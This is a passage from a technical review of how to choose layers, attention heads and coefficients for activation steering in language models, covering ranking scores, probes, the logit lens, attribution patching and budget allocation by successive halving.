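which always falls. Along the steering vector in the example, B is 37.5 and W is 12, so D drops from 37.5/49.5 = 0.76 at σ = 1 to 37.5/85.5 = 0.44 at σ = 2. Any two layers that differ only in σ get opposite rankings.

The full method also rescales each coordinate before measuring distances. In the example, this narrows the gap, giving tree lengths of 3.6 and 4.3, but keeps the order. Real layers differ in more ways than σ, which is why the two scores sometimes select the same layer. The theorem covers only discriminability, not the consistency term.

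The theorem proves that the rankings can conflict, but it doesn't show which one is right. It is not obvious why widely spread differences should make a layer good to steer at. The paper warns that spread is bad when the differences form two separate clusters, because their average then points between the clusters and represents neither. The method therefore also reports the longest line in the tree as a fraction of the total length. A high value means that one long gap, caused by either two clusters or one odd pair, accounts for much of the score.

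The tests' question format produces two clusters by itself. The answer that shows the behaviour is "Yes" in half of the pairs and "No" in the rest. Each pair's difference therefore includes the contrast between the two words, with a positive sign in one half and a negative sign in the other. In Llama 8B, this split the 700 pairs into two groups of 350 at every layer. Averaging the pairs cancels the contrast, so it does not affect the steering vector, but it does affect scores that depend on individual pairs.

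### What happened when the scores competed

*TopoSteer* tested the scores on six behaviours, including conscientiousness and self-awareness, in five models. The measure was the probability that the model gave to the answer that shows the behaviour. The comparison included a random choice from the middle third of the layers. These are the average probabilities, in per cent, when each method steered at one layer:

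| Model | Unsteered | Random | D | D + C | Tree length | Tree length, directions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

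The last column is a variant that shrinks every difference to the same length before building the tree, so that only directions count.

Choosing layers by discriminability alone did worse than choosing them at random in 10 of the 15 comparisons, which covered steering at one, two or three layers at once. In Qwen2.5 3B, it did worse than no steering every time.

The paper reports that the directions-only variant of its method beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. The variant using the score that the theorem covers won seven, tied one and lost seven. With steering at one layer, the methods differ by less than one point on both Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, so most of the evidence for the tree comes from the smaller models.

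The largest differences are on Qwen2.5 3B. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and the directions-only tree chose layers 33 to 35, the last three of the model's 36 layers. The probability of the conscientious answer was 69% without steering, 52% with LayerNavigator's layers and 85% with the tree's. Steering this close to the output acts almost directly on the next word, which suits a test with one-word answers. Steering the same layers might have less effect on a long response.

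The directions-only result seems to conflict with using alignment to rank layers. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance between pairs is 2 − 2 × their average cosine, so low alignment means large distances and usually a long tree. The variant that did best in this test therefore tends to favour the layers that Robertson and colleagues would leave out. The two studies used different models, behaviours, prompts and scoring, and neither tested the other's score, so it is unclear which result would hold in a direct comparison.

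Discriminability's poor results also seem to contradict Hundia and colleagues, since D and d′ are closely related. The coefficient probably explains part of the difference. *TopoSteer* fixed it at 1 for every layer, so a good layer that needed a larger coefficient would have looked poor, whereas Hundia and colleagues tried five coefficients at each layer. They also steered at each of the top three layers separately and kept the best, while the comparison in *TopoSteer* steered at all the chosen layers together without testing any of them first. The two results are compatible if d′ is useful for choosing a few layers to test but unreliable for choosing one to use without testing. The results for last-response-token vectors also fit this explanation, since the top layer alone recovered 33% of the gain and the best of the top three recovered 90%.

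Scores computed on the unsteered model may also become inaccurate once steering begins. *TopoSteer* tried recomputing them after adding each layer, which requires another pass over the contrastive pairs. In some cases this changed which method performed best, but it gave no consistent improvement.

Steered trial runs can improve on scores computed from stored activations alone. *TopoSteer* also compared its tree with W2S-Multi, which uses such runs to learn which layers suit each input. W2S-Multi reached an average probability of 81.3%, against 78.9% for the tree, but it took 15.9 minutes per model instead of 8.4, and its text was slightly less fluent. Some of its advantage may come from choosing different layers for different inputs, which a single ranking can't do.

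### Predicting how hard a behaviour will be to steer

Stored activations can also help set the search budget for a behaviour. Two behaviours can have equally high alignment at their best layers and still differ in how long the search takes. Robertson and colleagues attribute part of this difference to whether a behaviour's direction changes from one question to another.

Because they combined five prompt pairs with 100 questions, they could separate the cosines by source. Call the average cosine between differences from the same question γ, and the average between differences from different questions λ. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible couples come from the same question, so

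alignment = 0.008γ + 0.992λ.

They define a behaviour's granularity at a layer as

granularity = γ / alignment,

and average it over all layers.

Suppose two questions have two differences each. If all four differences are (1, 0), every cosine is 1 and the granularity is 1. If the first question gives (1, 0) twice and the second gives (0, 1) twice, γ is still 1, but only two of the six pairs of differences match, so alignment falls to 1/3 and granularity rises to 3. The differences within each question are identical, but no single vector fits both questions well. The average, (0.5, 0.5), is at 45 degrees to every difference.

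Real values are much closer together. In Gemma 3 27B they range from 0.73 for hallucination to 1.18 for a habit of citing books and news outlets, with sycophancy at 0.97. Values below 1 are possible because two differences from the same question always come from different prompt pairs, whereas differences from different questions sometimes share a pair. Granularity tends to be low for abstract behaviours and high for narrow ones, such as constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

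Across the 60 combinations of behaviour and model, granularity correlated at 0.44 with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility, and at −0.46 with the best utility itself. Correlations of this size account for about a fifth of the variation, so an individual prediction can easily be wrong. Pooling the models may also strengthen the correlation with best utility, because Gemma 3 27B has both the lowest average granularity and the highest average utility. Robertson and colleagues report that the correlations are mostly significant within single models as well.

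They found no way to build a single vector that avoids the problem. On average, 42% of the variation in direction came from the question, 16% from the prompt pair, and the remaining 42% from particular combinations of the two. For eight behaviours in Gemma 3 27B, giving less weight to inconsistent prompt pairs raised utility by 0.1 points, dropping the worst pair lowered it by 0.7, and steering along the main direction in which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8. High granularity is therefore a reason to plan a longer search, accept a lower limit on what steering can achieve, or consider vectors that change with the input. Because granularity is averaged over layers, it can't help choose among them.

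Stored activations can also help fix other defects in a vector. A few unusually long differences can dominate the average, and scaling all differences to the same length before averaging prevents this. In Gemma 3 27B, this improved results for 12 of the 20 behaviours and lowered none by more than one point. The differences from some prompt pairs may also point in another direction from the rest. For hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, this was true of two of the five pairs at most layers, and leaving them out raised the best utility by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, the same procedure excluded a different two pairs and lowered utility by 1.3 points. Robertson and colleagues therefore leave pairs out only after a pilot of about a dozen evaluations.

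### Ranking attention heads, and a method from robotics

The scores so far rank whole layers with simple formulas. Attention heads are harder to rank because a model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand of them. A common approach is to train a linear classifier on each head's output and rank the heads by classifier accuracy. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a head may carry information about a behaviour in a form that no linear classifier can detect.

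One method, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains a small network for each attention head that compresses the head's activations into a short sequence of codes from a learned list. The training pushes examples with the same label toward similar codes. Two more small networks then learn which sequences are typical of positive examples and which are typical of negative ones. The head's score is the probability that these networks rate a randomly chosen positive example as more positive than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect separation. The method steers at the highest-scoring heads and steers more strongly at those with higher scores.

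In tests on truthfulness across several Llama and Qwen models, Zhan and colleagues improved on the linear-classifier method by 20% on average. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods' lists of the top 48 heads had little overlap. The improvement combines a better choice of heads with the adjusted strengths, so it doesn't measure the effect of the ranking alone. Ranking heads this way requires training separate networks for every head, but it doesn't require any steered responses.

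Robotics offers a method that needs no training. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer the models that control robot arms. In place of a vector they use a conceptor, a filter that keeps the directions in which activations vary a lot and weakens the others. A direction with variance λ gets the weight

λ / (λ + 1/a²),

where a is a setting called the aperture. With a = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its strength and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%.

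Miao and colleagues choose the layer using the quota, which is the average weight over all directions. They then narrow the range of apertures by measuring how much the filters for successful and failed attempts overlap. This recovered 93% of the best configuration's performance while testing at most 3 to 8% of the full grid. The result is encouraging for low-compute selection in general, but robot controllers are different enough from chat models that it is weak evidence about where to steer against sycophancy.

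### What a short list does for the budget

In the running example, keeping the 15 best-aligned of the 60 layers reduces the 540 configurations to 135. Dividing the 5,000 pulls equally then gives each configuration 37 pulls instead of nine, which lowers the standard error of each average from 0.10 to 0.05. If every configuration had a true mean of 0.50, the highest average would typically be about 0.63 by luck, compared with 0.80 for all 540 configurations.

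Keeping only the three layers with the highest d′ would leave 27 configurations with 185 pulls each and a standard error of 0.02. Comparisons within this list would be much more precise, but the search could not find a good layer that the list left out, however many pulls it used. Because several scores conflict and there are large misses on individual behaviours, the longer list is safer for a first search.

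Dividing the pulls equally among 135 configurations is still wasteful. Many will be clearly poor after a few pulls, while 37 pulls each are too few to separate the best ones. If two configurations were tested on separate prompts and their true means differed by 0.05, the worse one would still have the higher average about 24% of the time.

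## When a cheap predictor can be trusted

If a shortlist leaves out every good layer, the search still returns the best layer on the list, and the engineer gets no sign that anything went wrong. A shortlist can miss the good layers because the ranking scores measure how clearly a behaviour shows in a layer's activations, while steering also depends on what the later layers do when those activations change.

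### Why a readable layer may not be a controllable one

The usual tool for reading a layer's activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect whether something is present in them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, using prompts with one-word answers, such as sums ("2 + 5 =") and sequences of days or months. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. On the sequence prompts, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

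High accuracy is easy to reach in this setting. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, so training will nearly always find some combination of them that separates two groups of a few hundred prompts, whether or not the later layers respond to that combination. The groups may also have been unequal in size. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so if Billa trained the probes on that split, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 98% of the time.

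The direction that best separates activations can also be a poor choice for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with conflicting instructions. The direction with the best separation reached 0.156 on the behaviour score and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probe directions reached 0.530.

Probe accuracy sometimes indicates which layers are best for steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two across the layers of speech models. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. For speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the best layers were 9 and 23. The paper found no rule for choosing layers that holds across architectures. In *Steering the Language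 Axis* (2026), which steered the language that models write in, the best layers varied with the model, its size, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that information readable from the activations may be a by-product with no causal link to the output.

Researchers who edit models met this problem earlier. They would locate the part of a network that seemed to hold a fact, edit it, and take a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) pointed out that a successful edit doesn't show whether stronger localisation means better editing, whether the location is necessary, or whether another location would have worked better. The last limitation matters most for a steering search, because an engineer who finds a layer that works after testing only a shortlist still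 doesn't know whether a layer left off it would work better.

### Reading a layer through the model's output step

Billa's alternative to a trained probe is the logit lens, a method from 2020. A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to the stream at an earlier layer, as though the model ended there. A layer's lens score is the share of prompts for which the top-scoring token is the right answer. Nothing is fitted to the prompts, so the score can't benefit from a direction that separates the prompts but that the output step doesn't use.

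The output step is roughly linear. If C stands for it, h for the stream and v for the steering vector, then

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v).

Steering should therefore work where C(v) gives the target token a high score. To test this, Billa chose a target answer for each of five kinds of prompt, built a difference-in-means vector for it, and steered at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The layers run from 0 to 25. The last three columns give the effect of steering at the chosen layer as a share of the best effect at any layer:

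| Prompts | Best layer | Highest lens score | Effect at that layer | Effect at layer 24 | Effect at the best probe's layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 99.7% | – |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 79% | 40% |

The lens score was highest at a best or near-best layer for four of the five. For geography, it was highest at the final layer, where steering did almost nothing, but the margin was small (0.28 at layer 25 and 0.26 at layer 22). In a second comparison, Billa excluded the final layer, where the lens often gives odd results, and the score was then highest at the best layer for geography too.

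Always steering at layer 24 would have worked nearly as well as choosing layers by the lens score. The score and the steering effect have a correlation of 0.78 across layers and prompt types, partly because both rise with depth. Controlling for depth lowers the correlation to about 0.51. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer and detects answers earlier. The layers it selected were worse for steering on four of the five prompt types, and on arithmetic the steering effect was slightly negative.

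The lens score also helped predict whether a concept could be steered at all. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", a concept's highest lens score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect in each of five models. Some of that correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read at any layer, since these hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three. Parity was an exception, with a lens score of 0.27 and an effect below 0.01. When its vector was passed through the output step, the word "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens.

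All of these tests used answers one token long. Sycophancy has no single right token, so the lens score isn't defined for it. Billa suggests scoring only the first token, averaging over the tokens of a response, or adding up the probability of a set of suitable tokens, but leaves systematic tests to later work. The lens score was also zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers in the four transformer models that Billa compared. In Gemma 3 27B, most of the best layers that Robertson and colleagues found for free-text behaviours lie about halfway through the network, so a shortlist based on the lens would probably have left them out.

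### Estimating an effect from gradients

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when an activation changes slightly, so it takes the later layers into account. One backward pass gives this slope for every component. Attribution patching uses the slopes to estimate the effects of interventions without running them.

The exact method is activation patching. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one of them, replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives the model Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with

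estimated effect = g · δ,

where g is the gradient and δ the change in the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component.

An engineer could set δ to αv and estimate the effect of a steering vector at every layer in the same way. The published tests patch activations between prompts, so their accuracy figures may not apply to steering. The estimate is also proportional to the coefficient α, so it can't show the value at which the generated text becomes incoherent.

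A straight-line estimate fails when the output responds along a curve. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), an S-shaped curve that describes how an attention weight responds to a change in one of its inputs. The activation a starts at −4, where the curve is almost flat, and an intervention raises it to 4:

| Method | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Slope at the start | 0.14 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | 0.69 |
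| Slope and curvature, in four steps | 0.99 |
| Exact effect | 0.96 |

The slope alone underestimates the effect almost sevenfold, so a ranking based on it could miss an important component. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects can also hide a component. For example, a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 give a total of 0.10. If an estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too strong, at −0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01.

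Kramár and colleagues addressed both problems. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly, then uses slopes for the rest of the network. It also repeats the backward pass, removing a different layer's contribution to the gradient each time, so that effects that cancel in one pass show up in another. They then patch the top-ranked components exactly, which reveals any that the estimate ranked too high but not those it ranked too low.

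The researchers patch random subsets of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect they could have missed. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If the averages are 0.12 and 0.10, the component's effect is probably about 0.02, and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper limit on it. The largest of these limits bounds the biggest undiscovered effect at the chosen confidence level. The method assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

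Attribution patching is most useful for small sites such as attention heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues tested it only on such sites, and they cite a suspicion that its estimates are worse for whole layers, where an intervention changes more at once. There is also less need for estimates with layers, since a model has only a few dozen to patch exactly.

In 2026 a second-order correction made it possible to flag unreliable estimates in advance. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect as

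effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes. Their reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In the S-curve example it is 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9, a clear warning. The procedure is to screen every component with the slope, flag those with a high score, and fix only the flagged ones by adding the second term, which takes one more backward pass for each.

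In GPT-2, correcting the estimates for only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, using 28% of the compute. One attention head in layer 4 ranked 7th by true effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 exceeded the threshold of 0.3, so it was flagged, and the correction moved it up to 12th. However, flags are often false alarms. In Pythia 410M, the same threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

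The correction works much better on some tasks than on others. These figures are the average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Slope only | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
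| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia 410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In Pythia, the change in activation was so large that a one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Steering with a high coefficient also changes activations by a large amount, so an engineer who tries this correction should use several steps. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times greater than that of the component alone, and almost unrelated to it. Most of the error therefore comes from the downstream layers, which scores based on stored activations leave out.

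A few exact measurements can also correct the estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts within a task. The method measures some components exactly and adds a learned correction to the estimates for the others. Real steering trials at a few layers could similarly show where layer scores tend to be wrong.

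### Predicting the coefficient

Layer scores don't determine the steering coefficient. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it for learned features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. They steered models toward refusing unsafe requests more often, testing eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 for each feature, and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

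The predictor is crowding, measured as the average cosine between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Adding α times one direction also pushes the residual stream along a neighbouring direction, by about α times the cosine between the two. If α is 5 and the cosine is 0.4, the push along the neighbouring direction is about 2. If the neighbours promote the same behaviour, a smaller α is enough.

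At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, crowding and the required coefficient had a rank correlation of −0.546, which means the more crowded of two randomly picked features would need the smaller coefficient roughly seven times in ten. The correlation was weaker at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B (−0.29) and in Llama 3.1 8B (about −0.2), and it faded in deep layers. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of the 100 features did not reach the target at any coefficient. In Qwen3 8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could be steered at all, but not how large a coefficient it needed.

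Crowding can help in choosing which features to try first, but not which coefficient to start from, because a regression on crowding explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient's size. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects. Crowded features may well have more side effects, since their neighbours can promote other behaviours.

All such predictions assume that a model responds to a vector in a fairly orderly way, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this isn't always true. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, one at each of four coefficients, and two vectors that each steer toward a different task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third. A poor result at a coefficient of 1 is therefore weak evidence about a coefficient of 3, and an engineer shouldn't discard a layer after testing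 it at one strength.

Hewitt optimised these vectors to have this property, so they don't show how often difference-in-means vectors have it too. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the optimised vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are also odd. The useful evidence for budgeting a search is how real configurations behave, and Robertson and colleagues found narrow, irregular peaks for some behaviours.

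### When rankings move or miss

A layer ranking depends on the prompts used to produce it. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested how strong this dependence is for LayerNavigator, the method that sums discriminability and consistency. They reworded all the training prompts with programs that swap synonyms, alter characters or replace words while keeping the meaning similar, then rebuilt the vectors and recomputed the scores.

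They report that the top-ranked layer moved by up to 17 positions, although some averages in their detailed results are as high as 20. The largest moves came from vectors built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The top-ranked layer for difference-in-means vectors moved less, with averages between 0.7 and 6.7 positions across three behaviours in three models.

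Le and Le also steered at every layer to find which one actually worked best. With difference-in-means vectors and the original wording, LayerNavigator's choice was within two layers of the best in eight of these nine cases, which is good evidence for the method, though it was 23 layers off in the ninth. After rewording, the choice was within five layers of the best in five cases and between 9 and 19 layers off in the other four.

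The programs searched for wordings that made steering fail, so ordinary rewording would probably harm steering less. An engineer can check how rewording affects the ranking by paraphrasing the contrastive pairs and recomputing it, without generating any steered responses. If the shortlist changes a lot, it should include the layers that rank highly under either wording.

The alignment shortlist sometimes fails even with unaltered prompts. In 8 of Robertson and colleagues' 60 cases, using it lost more than 1 point of utility out of 100, and the largest loss was 10.8 points. The shortlist missed the best layer in a quarter of cases, so many of the misses did little harm, presumably because another layer on the list was nearly as good.

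Stored activations can indicate when relying on the shortlist is riskier. In 21 of the 60 cases, the correlation across layers between alignment at the last prompt token and alignment averaged over the response was below 0.2. Restricting the search to the shortlist lost 0.84 points on average in those cases, compared with 0.24 in the others. A low correlation is therefore a reason to search more widely, but it doesn't mean that the shortlist has failed.

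In those cases, Robertson and colleagues search every layer that is in the top 15 on either measure, usually 20 to 25 layers. This cut failures from 8 to 4 and raised how often the search included the best layer from 75% to 83%. The clearest gain came in steering Gemma 2 2B to mention the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. The original shortlist left out layers 24 and 25, where steering worked best, and lost 9.1 points.

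That example is less impressive than it looks, because the wider list includes most of that model's 26 layers and Robertson and colleagues tested the remedy on the same 60 cases that had revealed the problem. Widening the list is still a precaution with little downside in a deep model. In the running example, going from 15 layers to 22 would give 198 configurations and reduce the pulls for each from 37 to 25.

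### Testing the shortlist and searching outside it

Published failure rates come from other models and behaviours, so an engineer should record how often the shortlist fails on their own model and behaviours. The engineer first defines a near-best layer, for instance as one whose best configuration is within 0.03 of the highest true mean. The shortlist succeeds for a behaviour if it contains such a layer.

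The success rate means little unless the engineer knows how common near-best layers are. If 8 of the 60 layers are near-best, a random list of 15 will contain at least one of them 92% of the time. If only 3 are, the chance falls to 59%. Testing some randomly chosen layers shows which case applies.

Evidence about the failure rate builds up slowly because each behaviour gives only one success or failure. After 10 behaviours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 20, it could be 14%. The engineer therefore needs some protection during each search, and can get it by reserving a fifth of the budget for layers that the shortlist leaves out:

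1. List the 45 excluded layers in order of depth. Pick one of the first five at random, then take every fifth layer after it, which gives nine layers.
2. Test each of the nine at three well-spaced coefficients. With 37 pulls for each of the 27 configurations, this takes 999 pulls.
3. Use the same prompts as for the shortlist, in the same order.
4. If one of these configurations scores close to the best on the shortlist, or above it, extend the search to the neighbouring layers and the other coefficients.

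Even spacing helps because neighbouring layers often perform similarly. Any run of five consecutive layers on the excluded list contains exactly one of the nine. If the engineer drew nine layers at random, the chance of including at least one of those five would be only 69%.

The reserve leaves about 4,000 pulls for the 135 configurations on the shortlist, or 30 each instead of 37. The cost of this depends on how much the configurations differ. Suppose their true means follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the engineer picks the configuration with the highest average score. Its expected true mean is

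centre of the curve + 2.6 × 0.10² / √(0.10² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of each average, and 2.6 is the typical value of the highest of 135 draws from a standard bell curve. If the centre is 0.44, the best configuration has a true mean of about 0.70. The search returns one with an expected true mean of 0.673 at 37 pulls each, and 0.668 at 30. When the shortlist is good, the reserve therefore costs about 0.005.

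Now suppose the shortlist's best configuration has a true mean of 0.60, while five neighbouring layers outside the shortlist reach 0.70. This difference is about as large as Robertson and colleagues' worst case. Without a reserve, the search returns a configuration with an expected true mean of 0.573. With the reserve, the engineer is certain to test one of the five good layers. If the nearest of the three coefficients gives that layer a true mean of 0.67, it will beat the shortlist's winner about two times in three. It sometimes loses because luck inflates the highest of 135 averages. The reserve raises the expected true mean to about 0.64, before any further search around the good layer.

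The table gives the average loss compared with a configuration at 0.70:

| Situation | No reserve | One fifth in reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shortlist contains a best layer | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Five neighbouring excluded layers are better by 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.06 |
| One excluded layer is better by 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

On these assumptions, the reserve is worth keeping if failures of the second kind happen more than about 7% of the time. Robertson and colleagues' rate of 8 in 60 (13%) is higher, but it includes losses of barely more than one point, which a reserve of this size would usually miss. The main reason to keep a reserve is to limit the damage from a large failure.

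Testing nine of the 45 excluded layers would probably miss a narrow peak at a single layer, because the nine have only a one in five chance of including it. Testing all 45 at three coefficients would add 135 configurations, and 1,000 pulls spread across them would allow only about seven each.

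## Dividing a fixed budget among candidates

An engineer can do better than equal division by using early scores to decide where the later pulls go. One approach is to drop weak configurations in rounds, which has proofs about the chance of error. In practice, researchers have searched for steering configurations by predicting the utility of untested ones from tested ones. Nobody appears to have published a steering search that uses a bandit method with a stated error guarantee, so the halving results below for the running example are calculated rather than measured in experiments.

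### Grids and random samples

Grid search is the simplest way to spend a budget:

1. Choose evenly spaced layers and a few coefficients.
2. Score every combination on the same number of prompts.
3. Keep the combination with the highest average.

Robertson and colleagues' coarse grid covers every fifth layer with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. In the 60-layer model, this gives 36 configurations with 138 pulls each, so every average has a standard error below 0.03. The engineer measures these 36 configurations very precisely but can't choose one between them.

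Uniform sampling, or random search, replaces the first step with a random draw. The engineer might draw 50 of the 540 configurations and score each on 100 prompts. If 10 of the 540 are nearly as good as the best, the sample includes at least one of them 62% of the time. If the engineer instead draws 50 from the shortlist's 135 configurations, and all 10 are among them, the chance is 99%. Random search tries all nine coefficients, while the grid tries only three, but it can leave long stretches of layers untested.

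### Successive halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a method now usually called successive halving:

1. Split the budget equally among rounds. The number of rounds is log₂ of the number of configurations, rounded up.
2. In each round, split that round's share equally among the remaining configurations, rounding down.
3. Drop the half with the lowest averages.
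4. Repeat until one configuration is left.

With 135 configurations there are eight rounds of up to 625 pulls:

| Round | Configurations | New responses each | Total responses each | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 135 | 4 | 4 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 68 | 9 | 13 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 34 | 18 | 31 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 17 | 36 | 67 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 9 | 69 | 136 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 5 | 125 | 261 | 0.019 |
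| 7 | 3 | 208 | 469 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 2 | 312 | 781 | 0.011 |

The search uses 4,870 responses, and rounding leaves the other 130 unused. Each finalist gets 781 responses, about 21 times the 37 it would get under equal division. If the finalists' true means differ by 0.05, the engineer picks the worse one about once in 2,000 searches, compared with 24% of the time under equal division. This assumes that the engineer averages all of a configuration's scores. The original method ranks configurations using only the current round's scores, which makes the proof easier but raises the chance of picking the worse finalist to about 2%.

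Halving also suits the hardware, because a GPU generates many responses at once and the engineer stops to compare scores only eight times. An older method, successive rejects, drops one configuration at a time and would need 134 rounds. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that running halving in fixed-size batches does not make it less accurate under practical conditions. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) reports that methods that discard options in phases of fixed length, as these two do, perform better numerically than the alternatives and have the best error guarantees for individual problems.

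With a budget of 5,000 pulls, standard halving cannot start on all 540 configurations. It would take ten rounds of 500 pulls each, which is less than one response per configuration, so it needs a budget of at least 5,400. Dropping two thirds of the configurations in each round cuts the number of rounds to six, and 5,000 pulls are then enough to give each configuration one response in the first round. *Box Thirding* (2026) and *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) both deal with budgets too small to sample every arm properly. The layer shortlist is more useful here because it removes configurations for a reason.

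### Losing a good configuration in round one

Four responses are very few, and a configuration dropped after the first round never returns. To estimate the risk, suppose again that the 135 true means follow a bell curve centred on 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The cut then falls at an average of about 0.44. A configuration with a true mean of 0.70 is lost if its four scores happen to average less than that:

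| True mean | Chance of loss, separate prompts | Chance of loss, shared prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 0.65 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 23% | 12% |

The last column uses the earlier correlation of 0.6 between two configurations' scores on the same prompt. Sharing prompts removes most of the danger.

These figures are approximate, because utility is 0 for garbled text and four such scores don't follow a bell curve closely. With separate prompts, the risk of dropping the configuration at 0.70 falls to roughly 2% in the second round and below 1% in the third. When several configurations are good, the search is less likely to fail than any single row indicates, because it fails only if it drops all of them.

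Starting with more configurations raises the risk of losing the one at 0.70. If the engineer adds the 27 test configurations from outside the shortlist to the same search, the first round has 162 configurations with three responses each, and the risk rises from 4% to about 7% with separate prompts. The full list of 540 would require starting with one response each and dropping two thirds, which loses that configuration about a third of the time.

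### The error bound and its difficulty term

For scores between 0 and 1, Karnin and colleagues proved that halving names the wrong arm with a probability of at most

3 log₂K × exp(−T / (8 H₂ log₂K)),

where K is the number of arms and T the budget. H₂ measures the difficulty of the problem. To compute it, rank the arms from best to worst, write Δᵢ for the gap of the i-th best, and take the largest value of

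i / Δᵢ²

over every arm except the best.

Suppose four configurations have true means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50. The gaps from the best are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Dividing each rank by its squared gap gives 2/0.0025 = 800, 3/0.01 = 300 and 4/0.04 = 100, so H₂ is 800. If 50 configurations with a true mean of 0.30 are added, the largest new value is 54/0.16, or about 340, and H₂ stays at 800. Clearly poor configurations therefore make halving only slightly harder, through the log₂K terms. Equal division gives each of them as many pulls as each of the two leaders, so the budget has to grow in proportion to K.

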